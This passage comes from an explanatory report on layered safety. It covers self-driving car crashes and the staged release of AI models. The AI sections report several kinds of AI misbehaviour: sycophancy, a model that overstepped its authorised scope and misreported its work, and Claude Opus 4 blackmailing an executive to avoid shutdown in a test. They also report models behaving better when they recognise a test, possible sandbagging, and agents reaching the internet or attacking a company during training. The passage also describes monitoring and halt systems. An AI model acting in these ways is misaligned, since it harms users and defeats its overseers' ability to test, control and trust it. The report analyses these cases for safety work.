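The data also provide little evidence about serious crashes. No real or simulated contact was likely to cause severe injuries, but by the 3/*n* rule this shows only that the software would have had fewer than one such contact every 2 million miles. Schwall and colleagues rely on simulation and track tests for evidence about serious crashes.

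By September 2020, Waymo had also driven 65,000 miles with nobody behind the wheel. It had one collision in that distance, when another car hit Waymo's from behind. That record is compatible with a true rate from one collision in 12,000 miles to one in 2.6 million. The argument for removing drivers therefore had to depend mostly on supervised miles, corrected for the effect of supervision.

### The crash in Tempe

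On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving software, and an operator sat in the driver's seat. The NTSB reconstructed the last six seconds before the crash from the car's data and an interior camera.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
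| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Changes to "bicycle" but doesn't expect it to enter the car's lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Changes to "other", partly in the lane, and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Changes to "bicycle", directly ahead, and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
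| 0.02 | Control passes to the operator | Starts to steer |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles an hour. The operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The software had detected the pedestrian early enough but couldn't predict where she was going. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept treating her as a new object. It also didn't account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

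Uber added the one-second delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the software didn't warn the operator during it. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision once the delay ended, the software didn't brake hard to reduce the impact.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes were unable to prioritize one system's commands if the two conflicted. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

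That left the operator to prevent the crash, but the operator was streaming a television show on a phone and had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

The NTSB names the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. Uber's part matters more for dividing safety effort, because such inattention was predictable from long-standing research on vigilance. Uber had originally put two people in each car, the second to record events. In autumn 2017, after a new tablet had simplified that job, it cut the crew to one, which let it run more test cars. Cameras faced the operators, but Uber rarely checked the recordings. The NTSB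 found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash, and Uber had given the operator a performance award a few months earlier.

Uber also knew about the hazard. It trained operators to watch for people crossing away from crosswalks, using motorised dummies on a test track, and operators told investigators they routinely met such pedestrians. A hazard common enough to include in the operators' training should also have been in the software's specification. The test fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, but few of those trips can have included someone crossing in the dark directly ahead of the car.

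The layers were therefore far from independent. Uber held back the software's braking partly because an operator was there, and it turned off Volvo's braking without fully replacing it. The operator had little to do on most trips because the software usually drove well.

Uber fixed several safeguards before it resumed testing that December. The new software kept an object's history and allowed for people crossing the road anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the software began to brake more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber also kept Volvo's emergency braking on, put a second person back in the car, and installed a camera that sounded a chime when the operator looked away for several seconds. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to submit a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and that the state have experts review the plan before issuing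 a test permit.

### Counting crashes with a monitor on board

Tesla started a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with about a dozen cars and human safety monitors. According to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026), Tesla reported 14 crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* (Gioino, 2026) gives an estimated 800,000 miles driven by mid-January, or one crash every 57,000 miles, and compares this rate with two figures for human drivers.

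| Human benchmark | Miles per crash | Crashes expected in 800,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Minor collisions, from Tesla's safety report | 229,000 | 3.5 |
| Crashes, from NHTSA | 500,000 | 1.6 |

Fourteen crashes in that distance imply a true rate between about one per 34,000 miles and one per 105,000 miles, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference, but the comparison is poor.

One problem is that the two crash figures cover different events. Tesla has to report very minor crashes. In two of the 14, a car backed into an object at one or two miles an hour, and in another, a stationary Tesla and a bus collided. People seldom report such crashes. Schwall and colleagues cite an NHTSA estimate that 60% of crashes with only property damage are never reported to the police. Correcting for this could raise the lower benchmark from 1.6 crashes to about 4, and contacts that cause no damage would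 still be missing. National figures also include much highway driving, while Tesla's cars were on the streets of one city.

Those differences make the robotaxis look worse than they are, while the monitors make them look better. If Tesla's monitors prevented the same share of crashes as Waymo's drivers did in 2019, the software alone would have had about 34 crashes instead of 14. The real number could be quite different, and outsiders can't estimate it from the crash reports because they don't include crashes that monitors prevented. To count those, a company has to record every takeover and simulate what would have followed, as Waymo did.

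So the 14 crashes don't establish that the software drives four times worse than a person, but they are still a reason for concern, especially the one in which a car drove straight into a fixed object at 17 miles an hour with a monitor on board. Monitors at companies other than Tesla have also failed to prevent crashes. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* describes 16 crashes of cars using Avride's software, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. Some of the cars had changed lanes into other vehicles. Avride later recalled 223 cars to correct their software.

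Tesla began removing its monitors in January 2026. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, counts 43 robotaxi crashes in NHTSA's data from July 2025 to September 2026, 19 with monitors and 24 without. The driverless cars had covered nearly 2 million miles, or about one crash every 83,000 miles. That is better than one every 57,000, but it doesn't show that removing the monitors was harmless, because the software and the routes may also have changed. A fairer test would run the same software on the same roads in the same months, with and without monitors.

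Newer counts are even harder to interpret. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, reports eight crashes in the first two months of service for Tesla's new purpose-built robotaxi. Some of these may already be among the 43. The fleet has also grown a lot, to an estimated 1,000 cars by October 2026 according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), so more crashes could mean more driving.

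### Help from a distance

Driverless services still employ people to help the vehicles, but the job is very different from a test driver's. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, describes the usual arrangement for Aurora's driverless trucks. A truck can request advice when it meets something like an unusual road closure, but the software follows the advice only if it finds a safe way to do so. If nobody answers, the truck should be able to pull over safely by itself.

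Waymo works in a similar way. According to its letter to Markey, about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars. The agents don't watch the cars continuously but answer questions the cars send, such as whether a suggested path around an obstacle is clear. The next available agent usually answers within seconds. The car often resolves the question before the answer arrives, and it can reject advice.

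Waymo has one agent for about 43 cars, too few to watch every car continuously. Seventy agents working around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, or less than two minutes for each of Waymo's 400,000 weekly trips, even if the agents never paused between questions.

Remote assistance can be useful when a car has stopped and its software can't find a way to continue, but it does almost nothing about sudden hazards. In the Tempe crash, the software didn't detect an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, so a request for help would have gone out too late. Waymo agrees that remote requests aren't meant for avoiding collisions. A company that replaces drivers with remote agents should therefore assume that the agents will prevent none of the collisions that the drivers used to prevent, and rely entirely on better software to prevent those collisions.

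As a last resort, Tesla's remote staff can drive a stranded car themselves. They can take control only when the car is moving at 2 miles an hour or less, and the software then limits them to 10 miles an hour. The low limit reduces how far the car travels during the delay in the video and control signals. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car moves about 4 feet at 10 miles an hour and 20 feet at 45.

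Low speed makes crashes less harmful but doesn't prevent them. By Motorhead's count, five of the 43 Tesla crashes happened while a remote operator was driving. In four of them, the car had stopped or couldn't continue by itself. More than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and its competitor Zoox describe no such case. Waymo has a tool that lets an agent move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but as of February Waymo had used it only in training.

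None of the seven companies would tell Markey how often its remote staff step in. Without that number, outsiders can't tell how much each service depends on people. Even with it, they could overestimate that dependence, because a car designed to be cautious may request help in many situations it could have handled alone. It would be more useful to know how often the staff's advice was wrong and what the car did next.

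### The school buses of Austin

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that displays its stop signals. From the start of the 2025–26 school year, Austin's school district reported Waymo cars passing buses that had stopped for children. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025, and Waymo recalled 3,067 cars in December to update their software.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes what happened next. Its findings are preliminary, and the NTSB has not yet determined a cause.

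On the morning of 12 January 2026, a bus stopped to pick up children, with red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped, as it should have. It then sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. There was no crash. Cameras on the bus recorded the violation, and the district reported another incident two days later.

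The recall covered the software generation this car used. Either the car hadn't received the update yet, or the update hadn't fixed the problem.

Here the second check did harm, because a person's mistake reversed the safe action the software had already taken. The formulas for combining layers don't allow for this, since they assume that a second check can only help. If Waymo's cars sent agents 100 questions a week about stopped school buses and the agents wrongly answered "no" to 2% of them, that would cause two violations a week, even if the software never made a mistake by itself.

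One remedy is to treat the two answers differently. A "yes" could keep the car stopped at once, while a "no" would need confirmation from a second agent or the car's own cameras. Two agents who each wrongly answered "no" 2% of the time would both do so about once in 2,500 questions if their errors were independent, but probably more often because they would see the same video. The car would also wait a few more seconds behind a bus that wasn't loading. Waymo already uses recordings of real events in training, so it could also insert recordings of stopped buses into agents' normal work and count the wrong answers.

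Markey's office says the case casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their cars will ignore dangerous advice. That seems fair, since this car followed it. The office also objects to Waymo's use of agents in the Philippines, who make up about half of the total, but the agent who gave the wrong answer was in the United States.

Five other vehicles also passed the bus that morning, so human drivers did not set a high standard. But one fault in Waymo's software can affect thousands of cars until the company fixes it. The school district was also better placed than Waymo's agents to notice the problem, because it had its own cameras, knew clearly what a car should do, and didn't have to wait for a request for help from the car.

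### A good average and a dangerous gap

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called this an imminent hazard to public safety and barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways starting 11 November. Paoletto reports that the department acted because cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrections.

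Waymo said the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries, then paused freeway rides in all its markets. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, notes that this was its second halt to freeway rides in California in 2026. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that the ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems. Carscoops reported that, by the end of November, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet.

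In the same month, Fortune reported Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, which found that the company's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This comparison is much better than the one for Tesla because injury crashes are less likely to go unreported than scratched bumpers, no driver on board can hide the software's mistakes by correcting them, and the distance is several hundred times as long. The evidence on deaths is weaker, since 270 million miles is only about the distance needed to show that the cars match the human death rate if nobody had died.

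The good record and the ban are compatible, because a large danger in a rare situation barely changes the average. Suppose human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over some distance and Waymo's cars had 180. Suppose also that one of the 1,000 human crashes would have happened in a construction zone, and that Waymo's cars are ten times as dangerous there as people are. Waymo's cars would then have ten crashes in construction zones, raising their total to about 190. They would still have 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, down from 82%.

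The average also leaves out close calls. A car that passes a school bus or enters a closed lane without hitting anyone does not add to the count of injury crashes. If the fault continues, it might not appear in the crash statistics until a child or road worker is injured.

An operator therefore needs to test rare but dangerous situations separately. For construction zones, Waymo could place closures on a test track, vary the cones, signs and lighting in simulation, and count every wrong entry on public roads, with or without a crash. By the 3/*n* rule, about 3,000 varied closures without a wrong entry would support an error rate below one in 1,000. That many trials is manageable, whereas waiting for enough injuries to measure the same problem would take far too long and hurt people.

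California's response follows the same logic. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the ban applies to Waymo's permits for both driverless testing and paid service. The cars can still use city streets, where most of their good record probably comes from. If Waymo's cars are also safer than people on freeways overall, the ban makes travel less safe, because some passengers will now make those trips with human drivers. The 82% figure can't settle whether they are safer there, since it may be a poor measure of freeway safety. Separate crash figures for freeways would help the state decide how long the ban should last.

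## Releasing AI models and agents in stages

AI developers also expand access to their models in stages, from a research environment to the public. They have to worry about harm to outsiders from the start, because a capable agent connected to a network can cause damage elsewhere even during testing.

### From training to general release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The table splits external deployment in two, because releasing a model to a few users first can reveal faults before they reach everyone.

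| Stage | Who uses the model | What is new | Checks before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | Researchers, in an isolated environment | Nobody yet knows how the model behaves | Tests for dangerous abilities and for ignoring limits |
| Internal use | Employees, in their real work | Access to source code, internal messages and company systems | A review of everything the monitors flagged, red teaming, and outside testing of the most capable models |
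| Limited release | A small share of customers, or vetted organisations | Requests that employees would not think of making | A comparison with the old version on specific faults as well as popularity |
| General release | Anyone | Deliberate misuse, and faults that reach millions of people at once | The earlier checks again, before each update |

*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese newspaper's summary of OpenAI's document, describes how the main protection changes between research and general release. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, because alignment (training a model to behave as its developer intends) isn't yet dependable enough to prevent harm. Once employees use the model outside the isolated environment, OpenAI relies more on alignment, classifiers and monitoring. After general release, it also investigates past activity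 across several accounts, which can reveal misuse that looks harmless in any one account.

A safety review comes before each new stage. It assesses the safeguards as well as the model, because a model that is acceptable in an isolated environment may be unacceptable with access to the company's source code.

In a limited release, OpenAI may give a new version to a small random group of users, or offer strong cybersecurity abilities only to vetted defenders. Vetting reduces misuse, but vetted experts differ from the general public, so their good experience is weak evidence of what will happen when anyone can use the model.

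### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), users reported that it praised almost any idea and supported delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed the company's checks.

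| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests that could block a release | Mostly about harm by malicious users |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the update |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some felt the behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

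OpenAI had to choose between the good measurements and the testers' unease. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty version was in general use for about four days, in a product that had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Monitoring caught a fault that testing had missed, but only after it had reached the public.

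OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but no release test measured it. The specification was therefore not at fault, unlike the insurer's seven-year rule. A developer can look for untested rules by going through the specification line by line and asking which test would fail if the model broke each one.

The trial with users was also weak because it judged the new model partly by the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the update had added as a training signal. These ratings can favour agreeable answers, so a model that had learned to flatter people would do well in the trial because of its flattery. This is another example of dependence between layers, since the same bias could affect both training and testing.

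OpenAI also thinks the problem may have come from combining several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. Testing each change separately could not have shown their combined effect.

OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement. That would have helped here, but the case doesn't show how often experts feel uneasy about an update that turns out to be fine. If they object to half of all good updates, always obeying them would hold back too many improvements. A developer could record each objection before release and compare it with what happened afterwards, to measure how often testers catch real problems and how often they raise false alarms.

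A slower rollout would have been an easier safeguard. If OpenAI had kept the release to 5% of users over the weekend, the fault would have reached about 25 million people a week instead of 500 million, and their complaints would probably have revealed it.

Tests before release can stop a bad model when they measure the right thing. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that the model had done worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope and at reporting what it had done. Jackson (2026) gives OpenAI credit in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* but objects that a private company shouldn't decide whether the public gets a potentially dangerous product.

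### Why test results may not carry over to use

Even a test of the right property can produce a wrong result for a general-purpose model, partly because people can ask the model to do almost anything, so testers have no fixed list of situations to sample from. The mix of requests also changes. OpenAI observed that by 2025 people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier. A failure rate measured on the old mix could be far too low for the new one.

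New tools are another reason. CFG's *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an article from a European think tank, points out that tools and supporting software can give a tested model dangerous abilities it lacked on its own. Further training can also remove its safeguards, sometimes for as little as $200. If the insurer tests an agent that can only read customer files and then lets it delete them, the earlier test covers only part of what the agent can now do.

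Models may also recognise a test and behave differently. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were tests. Shown one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the real test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Models were better at this with records of agents at work than with ordinary chats, which is a concern because agents can do more damage.

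A model's recognition that it is being tested matters only if it changes the model's behaviour. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Claude Opus 4 worked for a fictional company and could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in a test. The scenario was deliberately extreme, so neither figure is an estimate of how often the model would blackmail someone in ordinary work. The two groups of runs may also have differed in other ways, but Schoen and colleagues (2025), in work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, found causal evidence that awareness of being tested makes covert rule-breaking less common.

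Suppose a model misbehaves at those two rates and recognises 80% of tests. Testers would then measure a rate of about 16% (0.8 × 6.5% + 0.2 × 55.1%), although the rate in real use is 55%. Running more trials would make the estimate more precise but no closer to 55%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned that it had become more common for models to tell tests from real use, so this problem is unlikely to go away.

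Tests based on real work should be harder for a model to recognise as tests. Before internal use, OpenAI replays records of employees' past coding sessions to see how a new model tends to behave. Supervisors' records from later stages are useful for the same reason. If a developer finds much more misbehaviour in those records than in its tests, the tests are too easy to spot or cover the wrong tasks.

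### Danger before release

In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that testing just before release comes too late for some harms. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, contrasted AI with cars and toys, which mainly endanger their users. A check before sale suits those products. A powerful model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company, in three ways:

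- Someone may steal it. Withdrawing a model from public use doesn't remove this risk, because the developer still possesses it.
- An employee may misuse it.
- The model itself may pursue aims that nobody intended, during training or internal use.

METR still considers testing before release necessary, but recommends adding earlier tests, at the latest before widespread internal use. It also recommends better forecasts of future models' capabilities, stronger security, monitoring of internal use, and public disclosure of how the company manages these risks.

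Developers' policies already included some of this. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes commitments to evaluate models during training and after release. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for models with a "High" level of dangerous ability, but during development for those that reach "Critical". So the disagreement was mostly about emphasis and about how dangerous a model has to be before internal safeguards become compulsory.

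Events have strengthened METR's argument. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation attacked an outside company. In October, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) observed in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that risks were now emerging earlier, during development.

Testing a capable agent therefore needs its own supervision, much like driving an experimental car on a public road. Testing can even be riskier than ordinary use. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that testers may reduce a model's safeguards to measure its full abilities. Research can also involve far more agents than a customer would run. OpenAI once used 10,000 together on a mathematical problem, and nobody can check each action at that scale.

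The testing budget has to cover this supervision. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's monitors use about 20% as much computing power as the activity they monitor. At that rate, a developer that spends $10 million running a model in tests would need about another $2 million to monitor it, plus staff on call to answer the alerts. OpenAI had not previously monitored every training run that used tools. It now requires monitoring for all such training and evaluation of its more capable models, and it paused some training for two weeks while it improved its safeguards.

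### How fast can a developer stop a model?

In September 2026, an OpenAI agent gained limited internet access during training. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the agent ran for two and a half hours, according to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026). Most of the delay came after the person had begun investigating.

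OpenAI now has a central system that can halt any of its research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* gives a limit of 35 seconds between the decision to intervene and the end of the model's output. The system can halt a job even if the researcher forgot to include a stop function in the program, and if the system fails, the models stop too.

The 35 seconds covers only the halt, the last of the four steps a supervisor takes to catch a problem. Under the rules OpenAI published in August, monitors should raise an alert within 30 minutes of finding worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. A response that used all the permitted time would take an hour and 35 seconds, so faster alerts and decisions would shorten it much more than an instantaneous halt would. For one clear danger, OpenAI has removed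 the human decision, and software stops a job when it detects that the model has reached the internet.

A coding agent allegedly deleted 466 files a second. Even 35 seconds would be too long to stop an agent like that, so harm that fast has to be handled by limiting what agents can access.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI also proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any large reinforcement learning run (training in which a model tries tasks and software rewards its successes). Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration and admits that AI models are hard to analyse as rigorously as aircraft or nuclear plants. Documents that fall short of that standard could still be useful, because writing them makes a team state its assumptions while there is time to check them.

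People at OpenAI make most of these decisions. Under the 2025 framework, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees them. Outsiders need access to the safety case to judge whether the reasoning is sound.

### An outside review of a safety case

Google DeepMind published such a safety case in 2025 for internal use of its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concludes that the model is almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer didn't intend. The argument has three steps:

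1. Ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from causing severe harm.
2. A scheming model under similar oversight would therefore need to be as stealthy as the best humans. It would also need a basic awareness of its own situation.
3. In tests, the model showed neither ability, and lacking either one would be enough to make it safe.

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) report spending about four person-months looking for weaknesses in the case. They praise DeepMind for publishing it but object to how much it relies on human oversight and product tests.

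They argue that the first step in the argument about oversight is an assumption. The safety case doesn't specify who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can intervene or who can shut the model down. Ordinary oversight has also failed to prevent severe harm by people who weren't hiding anything. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

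AI models may be harder to oversee than employees because they work faster, produce more than people can read, and can repeat one mistake across many copies. In DeepMind's tests, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without being detected.

DeepMind had anticipated part of this objection. In its safety case, it acknowledged that models might act too fast for people to keep up, that reviewers might face too much AI-written code, and that commercial pressure might weaken oversight. But it judged that its argument would still hold in the near future. Barrett and colleagues answer that DeepMind neither estimated these risks nor explained why they were acceptable.

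The CrowdStrike and Knight Capital examples weaken the claim that a model would need exceptional stealth, even though both were accidents and the safety case is about deliberate scheming. If reviewers let through a harmful change that nobody was hiding, they could let through the same change from a scheming model.

The second objection is that tests of a product can't by themselves justify its use. Results for one version may not apply to the next. A model used internally might be able to alter the software that tests it. Managers under commercial pressure might overrule a safety concern, and the people who design the tests might lack the necessary skill. Aviation and nuclear power therefore also require evidence about how an organisation controls changes, checks its tools, trains its staff and makes decisions.

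The situational awareness tests also overlapped. Nine of the 11 depended on noticing that a configuration file had to change before the task could succeed, so Barrett and colleagues count only about three distinct tests. They consider the results moderate evidence that the model can't do the tested tasks, but weak evidence that it lacks the underlying abilities in real use.

DeepMind had conceded here too that its tests might be too specific and that a model might deliberately underperform. It may also be unfair to judge the document by the standard of an aircraft's safety case, since Barrett and colleagues couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to approve the model or published it as research. Evidence about an organisation also has limits. OpenAI had a review process with several kinds of check but still made the wrong decision when it released the sycophantic GPT-4o.

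The two objections reinforce each other. DeepMind set its tests at the level of the stealthiest humans because it assumed that oversight would stop anything less stealthy. If oversight is weaker than that, a less capable model could cause harm, so passing the tests is weaker evidence that a model is safe. A developer that uses human supervision to justify an easier test should therefore first measure how well the supervision works.

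### Human oversight in European law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and parts of critical infrastructure. The amount of oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The people assigned to it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
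- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely, with a stop button or something similar

When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Another article requires organisations using high-risk systems to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority.

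These requirements match the conditions for a successful catch fairly well, but Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate. A company could provide a clear screen, a training course and a working stop button and still have supervisors who miss most dangerous outputs. The word "effectively" gives a regulator some grounds to object. The company and the regulator could measure the catch rate by seeding faults and counting how many the supervisors catch.

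Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, so a general-purpose model isn't covered merely because it is powerful. A hiring tool built on that model is covered. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties. According to Fortune (2026), these include adopting a safety framework, which had been voluntary for OpenAI. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI assesses and reduces risks from released models and, in some cases, from internal use where a model might get around oversight.

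Under the Act's original timetable, Article 14 would have applied from August 2026 to uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Systems already on the market when the rules take effect generally must comply only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities have a separate deadline.

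## Choosing and revising the split

An organisation can compare ways of spending the rest of its safety budget if it knows roughly how often each failure happens, how much harm it does and what share of cases the existing layers miss. The rule is to spend the next dollar or hour of expert time wherever it removes the most expected harm, given the layers already in place.

Expected yearly harm is still the sum of *r* × *h* × *m* (frequency, harm each time and the share of cases that get past every layer) over the list of failures. If a new measure would stop a share *k* of the cases that now get through, then

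yearly saving = sum of *r* × *h* × *m* × *k*

Each purchase lowers *m* for the failures it catches, which makes anything else aimed at the same failures less valuable, so the organisation has to recalculate the savings after each purchase. It also needs a value of *k* for the cases its current layers miss, which are often harder than average.

### A worked example

Suppose the insurer now uses agents for filing, database work and claims, and expects three kinds of loss.

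| Failure | Frequency and cost | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Misfiled documents, which staff can put right | 2,000 a year at $100 each | $200,000 |
| Irreversible commands, such as a mass deletion | One every two years at $2 million | $1,000,000 |
| Drift, as claims payments slowly become less accurate | $20,000 a month | $240,000 |

The company can buy any of three measures for $100,000 a year each. The 13.6% and 89% below are the catch rates from Anthropic's trial with 1,053 testers, and the other numbers are invented.

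| Measure | Saved on misfiling | Saved on irreversible commands | Saved on drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification review and red teaming | $100,000 (50%) | $600,000 (60%) | 0 | $700,000 |
| Human approval of every action | $27,200 (13.6%) | $136,000 (13.6%) | 0 | $163,200 |
| Automated check, with a weekly human review of records | 0 | $890,000 (89%) | $120,000 (50%) | $1,010,000 |

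The automated check with weekly review is the best first purchase. It leaves yearly losses of $200,000 from misfiling, $110,000 from irreversible commands and $120,000 from drift. Adding review and red teaming would then save $166,000 a year, with $100,000 from misfiling and $66,000 from irreversible commands. That is less than a quarter of what they would have saved alone, but still more than they cost.

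Together, the check and the review save $1.176 million. Adding their separate savings would have given $1.71 million, which is more than the $1.44 million at stake.

Human approval would save only about $42,000 on top of the automated check, and less than $20,000 on top of both other measures, so the company shouldn't buy it. In the best option, people look for patterns in a week's records, which the automated check can't do, instead of approving every action.

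### When the ranking changes

The automated check's catch rate is the assumption that matters most. If it falls below 58%, review and red teaming become the better first purchase. That could easily happen, because Ji and colleagues found a catch rate of only 19% on ambiguous tasks in an independent test. At 19%, the check and weekly review would save $310,000, less than half of what review and red teaming would save.

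The company can estimate how much it is worth paying for a trial that would reveal the check's true catch rate. Suppose it thinks there is a 70% chance that the check catches 89% of irreversible commands in its own work and a 30% chance that it catches 19%. The check and weekly review would then save $800,000 on average, which still makes them the better choice. But if the company could learn the true rate first, it would buy review and red teaming if the rate were 19%, and its average saving would rise to $917,000. If it has money for only one measure, the trial would therefore be worth up to $117,000 in the first year.

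Human approval works much better if people have few decisions to make. At the 59.6% catch rate in Yan's experiment, it would save $715,000, slightly more than review and red teaming. Its cost also depends on the number of requests. At $60 an hour and ten seconds a request, $100,000 pays for 600,000 approvals. If the agents made only 60,000 requests a year and caused the same losses, approval would cost $10,000. It would then be worth buying even at a catch rate of 13.6% and with the automated check already in place.

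Review and red teaming may also look better over several years, because their benefits can continue after the spending stops. Suppose the company has $100,000 a year for three years, the fixes last, and the check costs the full $100,000 every year. Buying the review in the first year and the check in the next two saves $3.05 million, compared with $3.03 million for buying the check every year. The two plans are nearly equal, and buying the check every year would be better if a major update in the second year forced the company to repeat the review.

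Delay can have the same effect. With the automated check in place, the review saves $66,000 more than it costs in the first year. If the review delays the release by a month and a month of use is worth more than $66,000, the company would do better to release the agents with the check and carry out the review while they run.

Choosing one measure at a time can go wrong when two measures work only together. For example, an alarm that sounds at night and a night shift to respond to it each save nothing without the other. Both look worthless when judged separately, so the company has to evaluate them together.

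Expected harm is also the same for a $2 million loss every two years and $1 million of small errors every year. A company that couldn't survive the $2 million loss should set a limit on how often it may happen, meet that limit first, and use the rule for the rest of the budget. Regulators do much the same when they set a maximum frequency for fatal failures.

### Conditions that favour each kind of effort

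Many organisations will have only rough estimates. Even so, a few features of the system and its failures usually show which way to lean.

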